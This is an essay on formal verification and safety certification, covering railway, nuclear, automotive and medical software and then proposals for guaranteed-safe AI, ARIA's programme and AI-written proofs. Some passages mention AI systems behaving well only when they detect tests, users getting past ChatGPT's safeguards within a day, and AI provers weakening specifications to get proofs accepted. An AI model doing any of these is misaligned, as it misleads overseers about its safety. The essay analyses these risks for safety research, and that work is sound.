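In the 1980s, before the Paris transport operator RATP put a computerised train-protection system into service, people began to worry about the safety of its program, which had over 60,000 lines. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that engineers described the finished code in a mathematical notation called Z and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which they corrected before service began in 1989. RATP then decided to use formal methods more systematically and backed the B method, in which developers prove a program correct while they write it.

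The developer starts with an abstract specification and replaces it step by step with more detailed versions. Each step, called a refinement, needs a proof that the new version does only what the previous one allows. Suppose a program decides whether a train may enter a section of track:

1. In the abstract version, a set O contains every occupied section. The program may always answer "no", but it may answer "yes" for section s only if s isn't in O.
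2. The refined version stores a table that marks each section "free" or "busy", and answers "yes" if the entry for s is "free".
3. A linking invariant connects the two versions: every section in O has the entry "busy".

If the program returns "yes", the entry is "free", so by the linking invariant s isn't in O. The developer must also prove that every operation preserves the invariant. A section stays in O until the last carriage has left the section. If a programmer marks it "free" as soon as the front of the train reaches the next section, it is still in O, so the invariant is broken and the proof fails. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) explains that the tools generate the statements to be proved, called proof obligations, from the text of the two versions. The last refinement is simple enough for a translator to turn into ordinary code.

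Line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line, opened in October 1998 with 86,000 lines of Ada code generated from 110,000 lines of B. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that nobody had found a bug in this code since the proof was complete, either in later tests or in more than 20 years of service. They work for CLEARSY, which sells the B tools, but the record is still exceptional. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes a slightly weaker claim from an RATP manager, who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time".

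Lecomte and colleagues also report that a typical train-protection program produced 23,000 proof obligations. The prover handled 83% of them automatically, which left about 3,900 for people. Developers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover. They had to prove about 450 of these rules by hand, and those hand-proved rules are part of the trusted base.

Formalizing the requirements took more work than proof on New York's Canarsie line. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a mailing-list message, the team spent 28 person-months on formalization and nine each on refinement, interactive proof and functional tests.

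The proved program also needs correct data about signals, switches and slopes. Engineers used to check about 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand, which usually took more than six months. A tool now does this in minutes once someone has written the rules formally. Lecomte and colleagues stress that B alone can't make software safe enough for the strictest level, because the hardware can also fail. Line 14 therefore runs its program on a processor that adds check codes to its data to detect hardware errors.

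For New York's line 7, engineers used a related language, Event-B, to prove safety properties of the whole signalling system, including equipment and operating procedures as well as software. Proofs of whole systems are rare in aviation.

### The railway software standard

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, is the European standard for railway software. The older EN 50128 expires in Slovakia on 30 October 2026. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest.

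For individual software components, EN 50716 recommends formal proof at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. The standard's two approved combinations for SIL 3 and 4 both include testing and test coverage, along with either formal proof or static analysis, which examines code without running it. A railway developer can therefore choose proof over static analysis, but can't use it to avoid testing the way Airbus did with its unit proofs.

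If a developer uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept it and may check only that the developer applied it correctly. This makes approval more predictable than in aviation, where developers must justify several substitute activities in a first project with proofs.

The same standard marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four levels. Developers can still use them if they document their reasons, but few will want to defend that choice. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment, would clarify the provision without changing it. One clarification is that the provision doesn't strictly apply to support tools, which could matter for developers who want AI to help with proofs. CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

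*Software is infrastructure* (2025) makes the economic case for formal methods on railways, citing a European project that projected savings of about five times the cost. That projection covers one case, and the success of the B method is better evidence. According to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024), around 100 metro lines use Alstom's train-control product, whose code comes from B models.

### Reactor shutdown software

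The Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario has two independent systems that shut down a reactor when readings such as pressure go outside their limits. They were the first in Canada to rely entirely on software for this decision. The software consists of 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal, according to Kelly's *Parnas Tables*.

The Canadian regulator raised concerns in 1987, when developers had already written and tested the programs. It turned to the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. Wassyng describes his plan, in which engineers wrote down the required behaviour as precise mathematical tables, and analysts wrote a second set of tables from the code. A simplified comparison might look like this:

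| Pressure | Required output | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95 | Keep running | Keep running |
| At least 95 but below 100 | Same as before | Same as before |
| Exactly 100 | Shut down | Same as before |
| Above 100 | Shut down | Shut down |

(The middle band keeps the output from flickering when the pressure hovers near a limit.) The programmer has written "greater than" instead of "at least". A test finds this error only if it uses exactly 100, but the tables show it immediately.

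An independent team transformed the tables by hand in spreadsheets, without a proof assistant, and others reviewed each transformation so that one person's mistake couldn't determine the result (Lawford 2015, *Qualification of PVS for Systematic Design Verification*). The plant came online in 1990. The regulator concluded that the software would operate safely but that nobody could maintain it. It therefore licensed the system for a fixed number of years, on condition that the owner redesign the software.

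That condition made proof more attractive. Lawford and Wassyng explain that without formal verification, even a minor change leads to another expensive round of tests and reviews. A needless shutdown is also expensive because coal or gas plants have to replace the electricity. The owner's later verification work used the proof assistant PVS.

In Britain the dispute was about Sizewell B, the first British nuclear plant with a computer-based primary protection system. A minister told Parliament that nuclear inspectors wouldn't consent to the software's operation until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Part of the evidence came from MALPAS, a tool that helps analysts compare code with its specification. The title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, indicates that the analysis was retrospective,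 as at Darlington. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (Modern Power Systems) reports plans for the largest MALPAS proof so far, at the newer Hinkley Point C plant.

Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system that doesn't rely on a computer, so the primary software doesn't have to meet the reliability target alone. The two systems are less likely to fail together than two programs written for the same task, although an earthquake could affect both.

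British guidance still doesn't specify what evidence is required. For complex computer-based systems without reliability data, ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, asks for a case-by-case demonstration that examines the technical issues and precedents and, where warranted, includes an independent assessment. Asmis, in a paper on the approval model that grew out of Darlington, writes that regulators heavily emphasize tests, systematic inspection, standard processes and qualified people.

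### Four standards for cars

The main safety standards for automated cars deal with different ways of causing the same crash. In each of these examples, a car fails to brake for a pedestrian:

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software | A memory error stops the brake command |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that occur although nothing is broken | Glare hides the pedestrian from a working camera |
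| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training data contained too few people in wheelchairs |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | The manufacturer never considered people crossing between parked cars |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopedia, the standard recommends formal methods. But a proof that the software processes a camera image as specified doesn't help if the image doesn't show the pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, developers are therefore expected to search for such situations and reduce the risk from them.

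UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to argue that its product is acceptably safe, support the argument with evidence and have independent people assess it. The standard has long lists of hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

A company can also have a single part assessed. In May 2026, Synopsys announced that its MACsec component was the first product to receive an ISO/PAS 8800 certification, from the private assessor SGS TÜV Saar. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), MACsec protects data on a vehicle's internal network, and the assessment also covered predictable timing. Both matter because a late or altered sensor message could cause a crash. But if a camera system misses a pedestrian and reports a clear road, MACsec still delivers that report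 unaltered and on time, so the assessment provides no evidence about how well any car drives.

### One distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a car at speed v, behind another at speed w, to keep a distance of at least

vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, A is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it applies afterwards, and c is the front car's greatest braking. The first three terms are the threshold from the braking example, with ρ in place of the controller's cycle time, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If both cars stay within these limits and c is at least as large as b, the rear car can't hit the front car, even if the front car brakes without warning.

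Much of the dispute is about which values to assume. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². If the rear car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², it has to stay 79 metres behind. At 6 m/s², 39 metres are enough. A manufacturer might choose 6 m/s² so that the car can keep up with traffic, but the guarantee is then lost on any road where the car can manage only 4 m/s². With the lower value, other drivers will use the larger gap to change lanes, and the car will have to slow down repeatedly. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumptions such models should make about other road users but doesn't fix their values.

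The formula also compares only where the two vehicles stop. In 2019 Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast extended it to cover collisions while both are still braking. For example, suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² is following a truck at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². Ignoring the response time, the car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the truck needs 50, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. But the car is so much faster at first that it hits the truck after 0.7 seconds. This can happen only if c is smaller than b, and a proof would have to exclude that case explicitly.

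Regulators already use similar formulas. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane. When a slower car cuts in, and has been visibly moving sideways for long enough, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

closing speed/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The rule assumes that the car starts to brake at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. Authorities test the system in set scenarios and audit the manufacturer's documents, but they don't ask for a proof that the system always meets this requirement.

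### Current rules for automated vehicles

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and may then sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles later and order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover matters such as brakes and airbags, but none tests whether an automated system can handle traffic as a whole. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. States decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads.

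In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. A 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports from vehicles in service. The regulation originally limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes a licensed company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to pilot driverless passenger services first and implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

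The standard "careful and competent" describes people, and nobody has translated it into a complete formal specification. A proof could support part of the argument, such as the claim that the car always keeps the RSS distance, but the authority would still have to judge whether that distance is appropriate.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. The FDA later recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case for new pumps. To claim that a pump doesn't give an overdose, the manufacturer has to list the possible causes, such as a software fault, a wrong entry by a nurse or a leaking valve, and give evidence that the pump controls each one. A proof could cover the software's dose limit, but the manufacturer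 would still have to test the valve and study how nurses use the buttons.

A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Rejecting a bad safety case takes a sceptical reader, because a proof checker can only reject invalid proofs.

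Medical software raises another problem because developers want to keep improving it. In general, a US manufacturer needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
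- the methods and pass marks it will use to check each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners if the retrained version still detects 95% of bleeds in an independent test set. The manufacturer could then release that version without another application. Using the program on children would need a new review if the plan covers only adults.

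The FDA thus approves a procedure for producing future versions without seeing them. This makes sense only if the procedure is hard to exploit. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions on fresh test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing one test set creates a similar problem because developers gradually adapt the system to it. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts and requires monitoring after release.

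### Staged approval

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that regulators approve an autonomous system for particular uses in particular contexts and revise this list as evidence comes in. They compare this with drug trials, in which a medicine first reaches a few closely monitored patients. Their proposal has three stages:

1. In early-phase testing, engineers build a formal model of the system and check it in the laboratory.
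2. In transitional testing, they put the system into difficult situations under close control, to find where it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, the system operates in approved contexts under supervision, which regulators reduce as they learn more.

A system can move back to an earlier stage at any time. The paper's example is a delivery drone that has to land where it is if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. Suppose the regulator accepts one landing on a robot per 10,000 flights, and a robot is underneath in 5% of forced landings. If the drone loses its connection on one suburban flight in 1,000, the risk is one in 20,000, which is within the limit. If buildings in the city make lost connections ten times as common, the risk there is one in 2,000, which is above it. The regulator could approve suburban flights and refuse city flights until the designers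 reduce the risk, for instance by having the drone land on prepared rooftops.

The model gives engineers a formula for the risk, and each stage improves the numbers in it. This is a more realistic use of formal methods than trying to cover every city with one proof. But early stages provide little evidence about rare events, because tests of a practical length can't rule out low failure rates. The public also bears some of the risk in the last stage.

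California's permits already work roughly this way, with separate stages for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Staged approval let the state stop the service quickly, but it hadn't shown before the crash that pulling over could be dangerous.

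The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends a similar change for the US, with manufacturers showing that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use instead of leaving investigators to examine its safety after accidents. It calls for realistic test sites and simulations, independent analysis of incidents, and upgrades that remove the causes of those incidents from systems already in use. It also finds that existing AI guidance alone can't meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

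The National Academies committee is pessimistic about proof. It describes current verification methods as orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and considers it infeasible to scale them up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Verifiers have improved since the 2023 competition the committee cites. But it also points out that changes in the weather often can't be described as simple changes to pixels, a problem that faster verifiers won't solve.

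### Where proof works best

Lecomte and colleagues observe that companies rarely adopt formal methods unless a standard or a customer demands them or they make a process about ten times faster. In Paris the customer was RATP, which ran the line. It could insist on proof and also make sure that the proof's assumptions held, because it controlled the trains, the track and their maintenance. If a proof assumes a minimum braking force, the operator can test every train and withdraw any that fails. A car manufacturer can't inspect the tyres of every car it has sold or control the driver ahead.

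A closed environment also makes the specification shorter. A driverless metro with platform doors meets few pedestrians, and the signalling system detects which sections are occupied. Darlington's shutdown computer had 84 inputs and 27 outputs, so engineers could describe its required behaviour completely in tables. Both systems have a fallback that is usually safe, since a train can stop and a reactor can shut down.

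Companies can spread the cost of a proof across projects when requirements are stable. Alstom and Siemens, for example, reuse B models from one metro line to the next. A developer that retrains a perception network every month cannot spread the cost this way, because each version needs new evidence.

One part of a product can also meet these conditions when the product's environment is unpredictable. An infusion pump's dose limit, for example, rarely changes, and the manufacturer can specify it exactly without predicting what will happen in the hospital. A car's check of the RSS distance is similar, provided somebody chooses cautious braking figures and tests them on real roads.

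## Could certificates make general-purpose AI systems safe?

An infusion pump's dose limit can be written as one formula, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose AI model's outputs can cause harm, because the same model may write software, advise a patient and draft a contract. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

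The argument for certificates starts from the premise that tests aren't enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also notice features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it finds them.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support a numerical bound on a system's failure rate. In their example, if a car drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, because 95% confidence would require three million miles without an intervention.

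### World model, specification and verifier

The proposed guarantee has the same structure as other certificates. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

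The AI system can remain a black box. If the verifier can't prove anything about the whole system, it can still check each output before anyone acts on it, much as an operating system checks a program that comes with a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table lists three versions of each component, with their levels in brackets.

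| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | The verdicts of human judges (1) | Formulas for a few limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
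| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses (4) | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read (10) |

A single system can combine models with different levels of rigor, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much it hasn't covered. At level 9, the true probability of failure is no higher than the verifier's figure. But the definition of "guaranteed safe" also allows estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit. Such an estimate can be wrong whenever the computation stops, so a "guaranteed safe" system may not have a certificate.

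The world model can be wrong too, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the chance of a model error at each step, given none so far, is at most ε, a system with a proof for n steps will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose an AI agent acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 92% for a day, but only about 7% for 30 days. The real risk may be much lower, because many modelling errors do no harm, but the proof doesn't show that.

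### A laboratory that screens DNA orders

One of the paper's eight applications is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories need such DNA for medical research, but someone could also use it to make a pathogen. In the proposal, the three components are:

- **Specification:** the system rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxins or other harmful substances, and accepts those with beneficial uses.
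- **World model:** a description of how molecular structures cause disease.
- **Verification:** for each sequence, the system shows that the risk of a harmful use is below a conservative limit.

The difficult part is the world model, which would have to predict what a sequence does in a cell, what the result does in a human body and whether it spreads to other people. Biologists can predict some of this for some sequences, but nobody has a model that could be used to derive a sound limit on the risk for every sequence a customer might order.

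A much narrower specification avoids this problem. Suppose experts compile a list of dangerous sequences, and the machine must refuse any order that contains one of them. A program can compare every stretch of the order with the list, and a developer can prove that it never skips a stretch by using an ordinary loop invariant, without any biology. But the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list, so public safety depends on the experts who maintain it.

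### Why a powerful AI could help

Even a narrow proof can take years of work. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI would remove this obstacle. People would write the requirements, and an AI system would search for a program and a proof that it meets them. A simple checker would then accept or reject the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, mention that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could trust the result without understanding either the program or the AI system that produced it.

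Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace some neural networks with ordinary code, which is easier to verify. An AI system would work out what algorithm a trained network has learned and write that algorithm as code. This could work for a network that has learned to sort or to steer by a simple rule, but it is much less certain for one that recognises pedestrians, because there may be no short program that does the same.

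Their third idea is to start with hardware. Simple sensors, memory chips and processors would each have a proof, based on physics, that they meet their specification and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then combine them into larger systems and derive each system's proof from the proofs of its parts. Possible products include AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

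A chip might be designed to stop unless it receives a new signed permission every 24 hours. The specification for this rule is short and doesn't describe what the AI system on the chip is doing. If the chip is proved to meet the specification, and the proof's assumptions about the hardware hold, the authority that signs the permissions can stop the chip within a day by withholding the next one. But the proof places no limit on what the system does during that day, or on copies that run on other chips.

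Dalrymple and colleagues describe how developers might train an AI system to produce the proofs:

1. One model translates statements from mathematics and computer science papers into a formal language.
2. A second model tries to prove them.
3. If a statement has a proof and is also useful for proving others in the way the original was, it counts as a correct translation.
4. Both models train on the successes and try again.

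The usefulness test matters because a bad translation may be easier to prove than a good one. For example, no one has proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but if the translation accidentally allows any two numbers in place of primes, the proof takes one line.

They suggest limiting the danger from the prover itself by training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only by adding facts to a formal library. Developers have mostly used general-purpose systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed the certificates in LLM2Cert, and Claude Code, which helped to write the Keel checker, both have wide knowledge of the world. A checker can protect users from false proofs by such a system, but it doesn't limit what else the system does.

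### Three objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson criticized these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that people can prove things about programs, but doubts that they can get strong guarantees about what an AI system does in the physical world. One reason is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start.

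Supporters reply that physicists already know the basic laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have good formal models for materials, fluids and circuits. This is true but of limited help, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell from particle physics, and engineers' models are approximations that they trust largely because of experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "very ambitious" to verify world models against the laws of physics, and name the immense amount of computation required as one of the main challenges.

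They have two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that others can criticise them. That is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough to prove anything useful.

The second reply is that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, the argument goes, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that avoids whatever is hard to predict, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's knowledge may also be spread across the weights of a neural network, in a form that no expert can audit.

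People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list what each person might do, without predicting which, and that the proof cover every possibility, as the earlier proofs did for gusts of wind. This works well for a robot arm that must stop when someone enters its cell, because the proof only needs a limit on how fast a person can move. For a chatbot that explains how to take a medicine, the possible reactions include swallowing the whole packet. Almost no answer can be proved safe if the model includes that reaction, but leaving it out excludes the people most at risk from the proof.

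A second objection, raised in the debate about Dickson's article, concerns the definition of harm. Suppose an AI agent sends an ordinary, correctly formatted request to a hospital's server, and the request triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the agent never causes such damage, the verifier would need a description of every machine the agent could reach, including its undiscovered bugs.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is vague and that proxies for it can fail when a capable system optimises against them. They suggest using several specifications at once, learning parts of them from data, or choosing conditions stricter than necessary. For instance, an agent with no network connection can't crash the hospital's server, but it also can't book an appointment there. They also expect future AI systems to suggest specifications and criticise those that people write.

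Tegmark and Omohundro's approach suggests proving something about the server instead. If the hospital can show that no request makes its server corrupt memory or reveal patient records, it doesn't matter whether a careless agent, a malicious one or a person sent the request. This task is much better defined, and programmers already know how to specify it. However, the proof protects the hospital only against the kinds of damage in the specification. For example, a fraudulent message that persuades a nurse to change a prescription may be a valid request.

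The third objection is that even with perfect laws, prediction requires initial data. To predict a drug's effect on a particular patient, one would need to know the patient's current state in far more detail than any instrument can measure.

A proof can allow for inexact data by covering every state compatible with the measurements. The braking car's certificate, for example, can allow for a distance sensor that is wrong by half a metre. This works when small differences at the start have small effects. In a crowded street or a living cell they may have large effects, and then the set of possible outcomes soon includes harmful ones and the proof fails. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-proof sensors would give a verifier more trustworthy data, but only about places where someone has installed them.

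The most convincing replies to all three objections therefore rely on narrower cases, such as a server, a chip or a list of sequences. Extending guarantees to medical advice or the economy would require world models and specifications that nobody has yet built. Future AI systems might help to build them, but even a theorem prover a thousand times faster can't supply the missing biology or decide which risks people should accept. Undecidability is a smaller problem than the missing models or specifications, because developers can build systems that are easier to verify.

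### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. The original plan centred on a gatekeeper that would let an AI system's proposals take effect only after a verifier had confirmed they were safe. Dalrymple's team wanted to demonstrate this in valuable applications and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers of this kind.

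Part of the money was for a phase that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. ARIA cancelled that phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

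He proposed instead to expand the range of tools for writing and checking proofs. His main idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. He cited the HACMS trials as evidence that this kind of protection works. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

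In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18 million for machine learning went to the tools. She says a second reason for the new direction is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It may later move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where one option is a controller with a verified monitor and backup, as in the Simplex design.

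Rapid progress in AI helps one half of the 2024 proposal, because it supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that machines would soon do much of the work of proof. The lack of consensus weakens the other half, because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a developer who doesn't use one. A verified firewall is useful even if no government restricts AI, but it limits the damage from only one kind of attack and doesn't make the attacking system safer.

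Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people check these, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part concerns who decides which risks are acceptable, and how a regulator can tell that a proof applies to the system in question.

She also lists as an open question whether AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters even if a checker examines every proof, because the programme wants AI systems to help write the models and specifications too, and a checker can't detect a subtly misleading assumption in them. The programme ends in late 2027, and the thesis presents no finished application that would show how well the approach works.

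### Proofs of existing software

Since then, the strongest evidence that AI can produce proofs at scale has come from Anthropic. In October 2026, its researchers and the formal-methods company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash open-source programs by running them on vast numbers of generated inputs.

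That choice makes the result more impressive, because these libraries had already undergone a lot of automatic testing. The proofs are about the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

The 180 million lines come to about 1.5 million per library and 375 times the length of the proofs about seL4. Length is a poor measure of what a proof establishes, though. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does only what a detailed specification allows, while a security property usually guarantees much less. A library that decodes images can satisfy a rule against writing outside its memory and still show the wrong picture. Anthropic and Theorem have a commercial interest in the method, so independent researchers should check both the properties and the proofs.

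This ability is recent. In a 2025 benchmark, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean required the models to write more of it. The three sets also contained different problems, so their success rates are not directly comparable. On an older set of Dafny tasks where the program was already written, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

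These figures are too old to describe current models. They also come mostly from short, self-contained problems, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can verify an operating system. The Anthropic result is better evidence about software that people use.

Clark Barrett, another author of the 2024 paper, has co-founded a company called &Truth to verify software with AI. He compares this work to the recent proofs of famous conjectures. But Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that software is much messier than mathematics and that someone first has to write down how a program should behave. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the famous conjectures state.

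### Proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a function that finds the largest of a list of temperature readings, and specifies that the result must be at least as large as every reading. A function that always returns the largest number the computer can store meets this specification, and the proof is very short. The developer adds that the result must be one of the readings. This rules out that function, but now no function can meet the specification for an empty list. If the developer lets the AI system choose an assumption to fix this, it could assume that the list has exactly one reading, and the proof would again be valid but almost useless.

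People make such mistakes too, such as the missing rule about duplicate requests in IronFleet, but automation makes them more dangerous. A person who spends months on a proof has many chances to notice that the statement is odd, while an AI system may return a proof in minutes. If developers reward the system for every proof that a checker accepts, they also reward it for finding weak specifications.

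Dalrymple argues that a checker's feedback is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a program has to be correct in all cases to pass. This is right as long as the specification is fixed and adequate. If the AI system can change the specification, its easiest way to pass is often to weaken it. LLM2Cert prevents this by not letting the model alter the statements it has to prove, and Cai and colleagues set Keel's theorems themselves.

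For large amounts of old code, people will probably want AI systems to write the specifications as well. On VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, the best model produced a correct program for 61% of the tasks but an adequate specification for only 51%. Current models would presumably do better. One application in the 2024 paper infers a legacy program's intended behavior from its code, then writes a verified replacement. But if an old payroll program rounds every salary down, even a better model can't determine from the code alone whether this is a bug or company policy.

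Translating a program from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, looks easier because the original can serve as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require the translation to behave like the original and to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. These requirements conflict if the original is vulnerable. Without its range check, the summing program reads outside its memory when n is 400, so a faithful translation would too. The developer has to require matching behavior only on inputs that the original handles properly, and decide what the new program should do with the rest.

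AI systems can help people find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking a system for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For the readings 12 and 19, the first version of the temperature specification accepts 500 as the largest reading and the second doesn't, which shows the developer what the first one lacks. Developers can also break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. Neither method finds a requirement that nobody has thought of and every candidate omits.

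### Securing the computers that run AI

Formal methods might also protect the infrastructure AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) opens this possibility to public discussion. Protecting infrastructure is a better-defined task than proving a model harmless, because data centres consist of hardware and ordinary software. It also matters for safety, because someone who steals a model can remove any precautions its developer built around it.

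RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center design that could protect trained models against the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, some connected by one-way data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols to control communication between them. Each component is as simple as possible, which also makes it easier to prove correct. However, operators have to accept limited connections and fixed software.

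Suppose a proof shows that the model's weights can't leave such a facility through any channel in the design. A thief would then need a channel that the designers left out, such as a corrupt employee or a side channel in the hardware. But the facility exists to send the model's answers to users. If one of those answers contains a working plan for a cyberattack, the protocols deliver it correctly. The proof covers who can reach the model, but not the model's goals or the quality of its advice.

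The same techniques can also confine the model. An AI agent that writes code could run in a partition proved unable to exchange data with anything except one review queue. The theorem about seL4's partitions is close to what this requires, and it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions.

### What developers offer now

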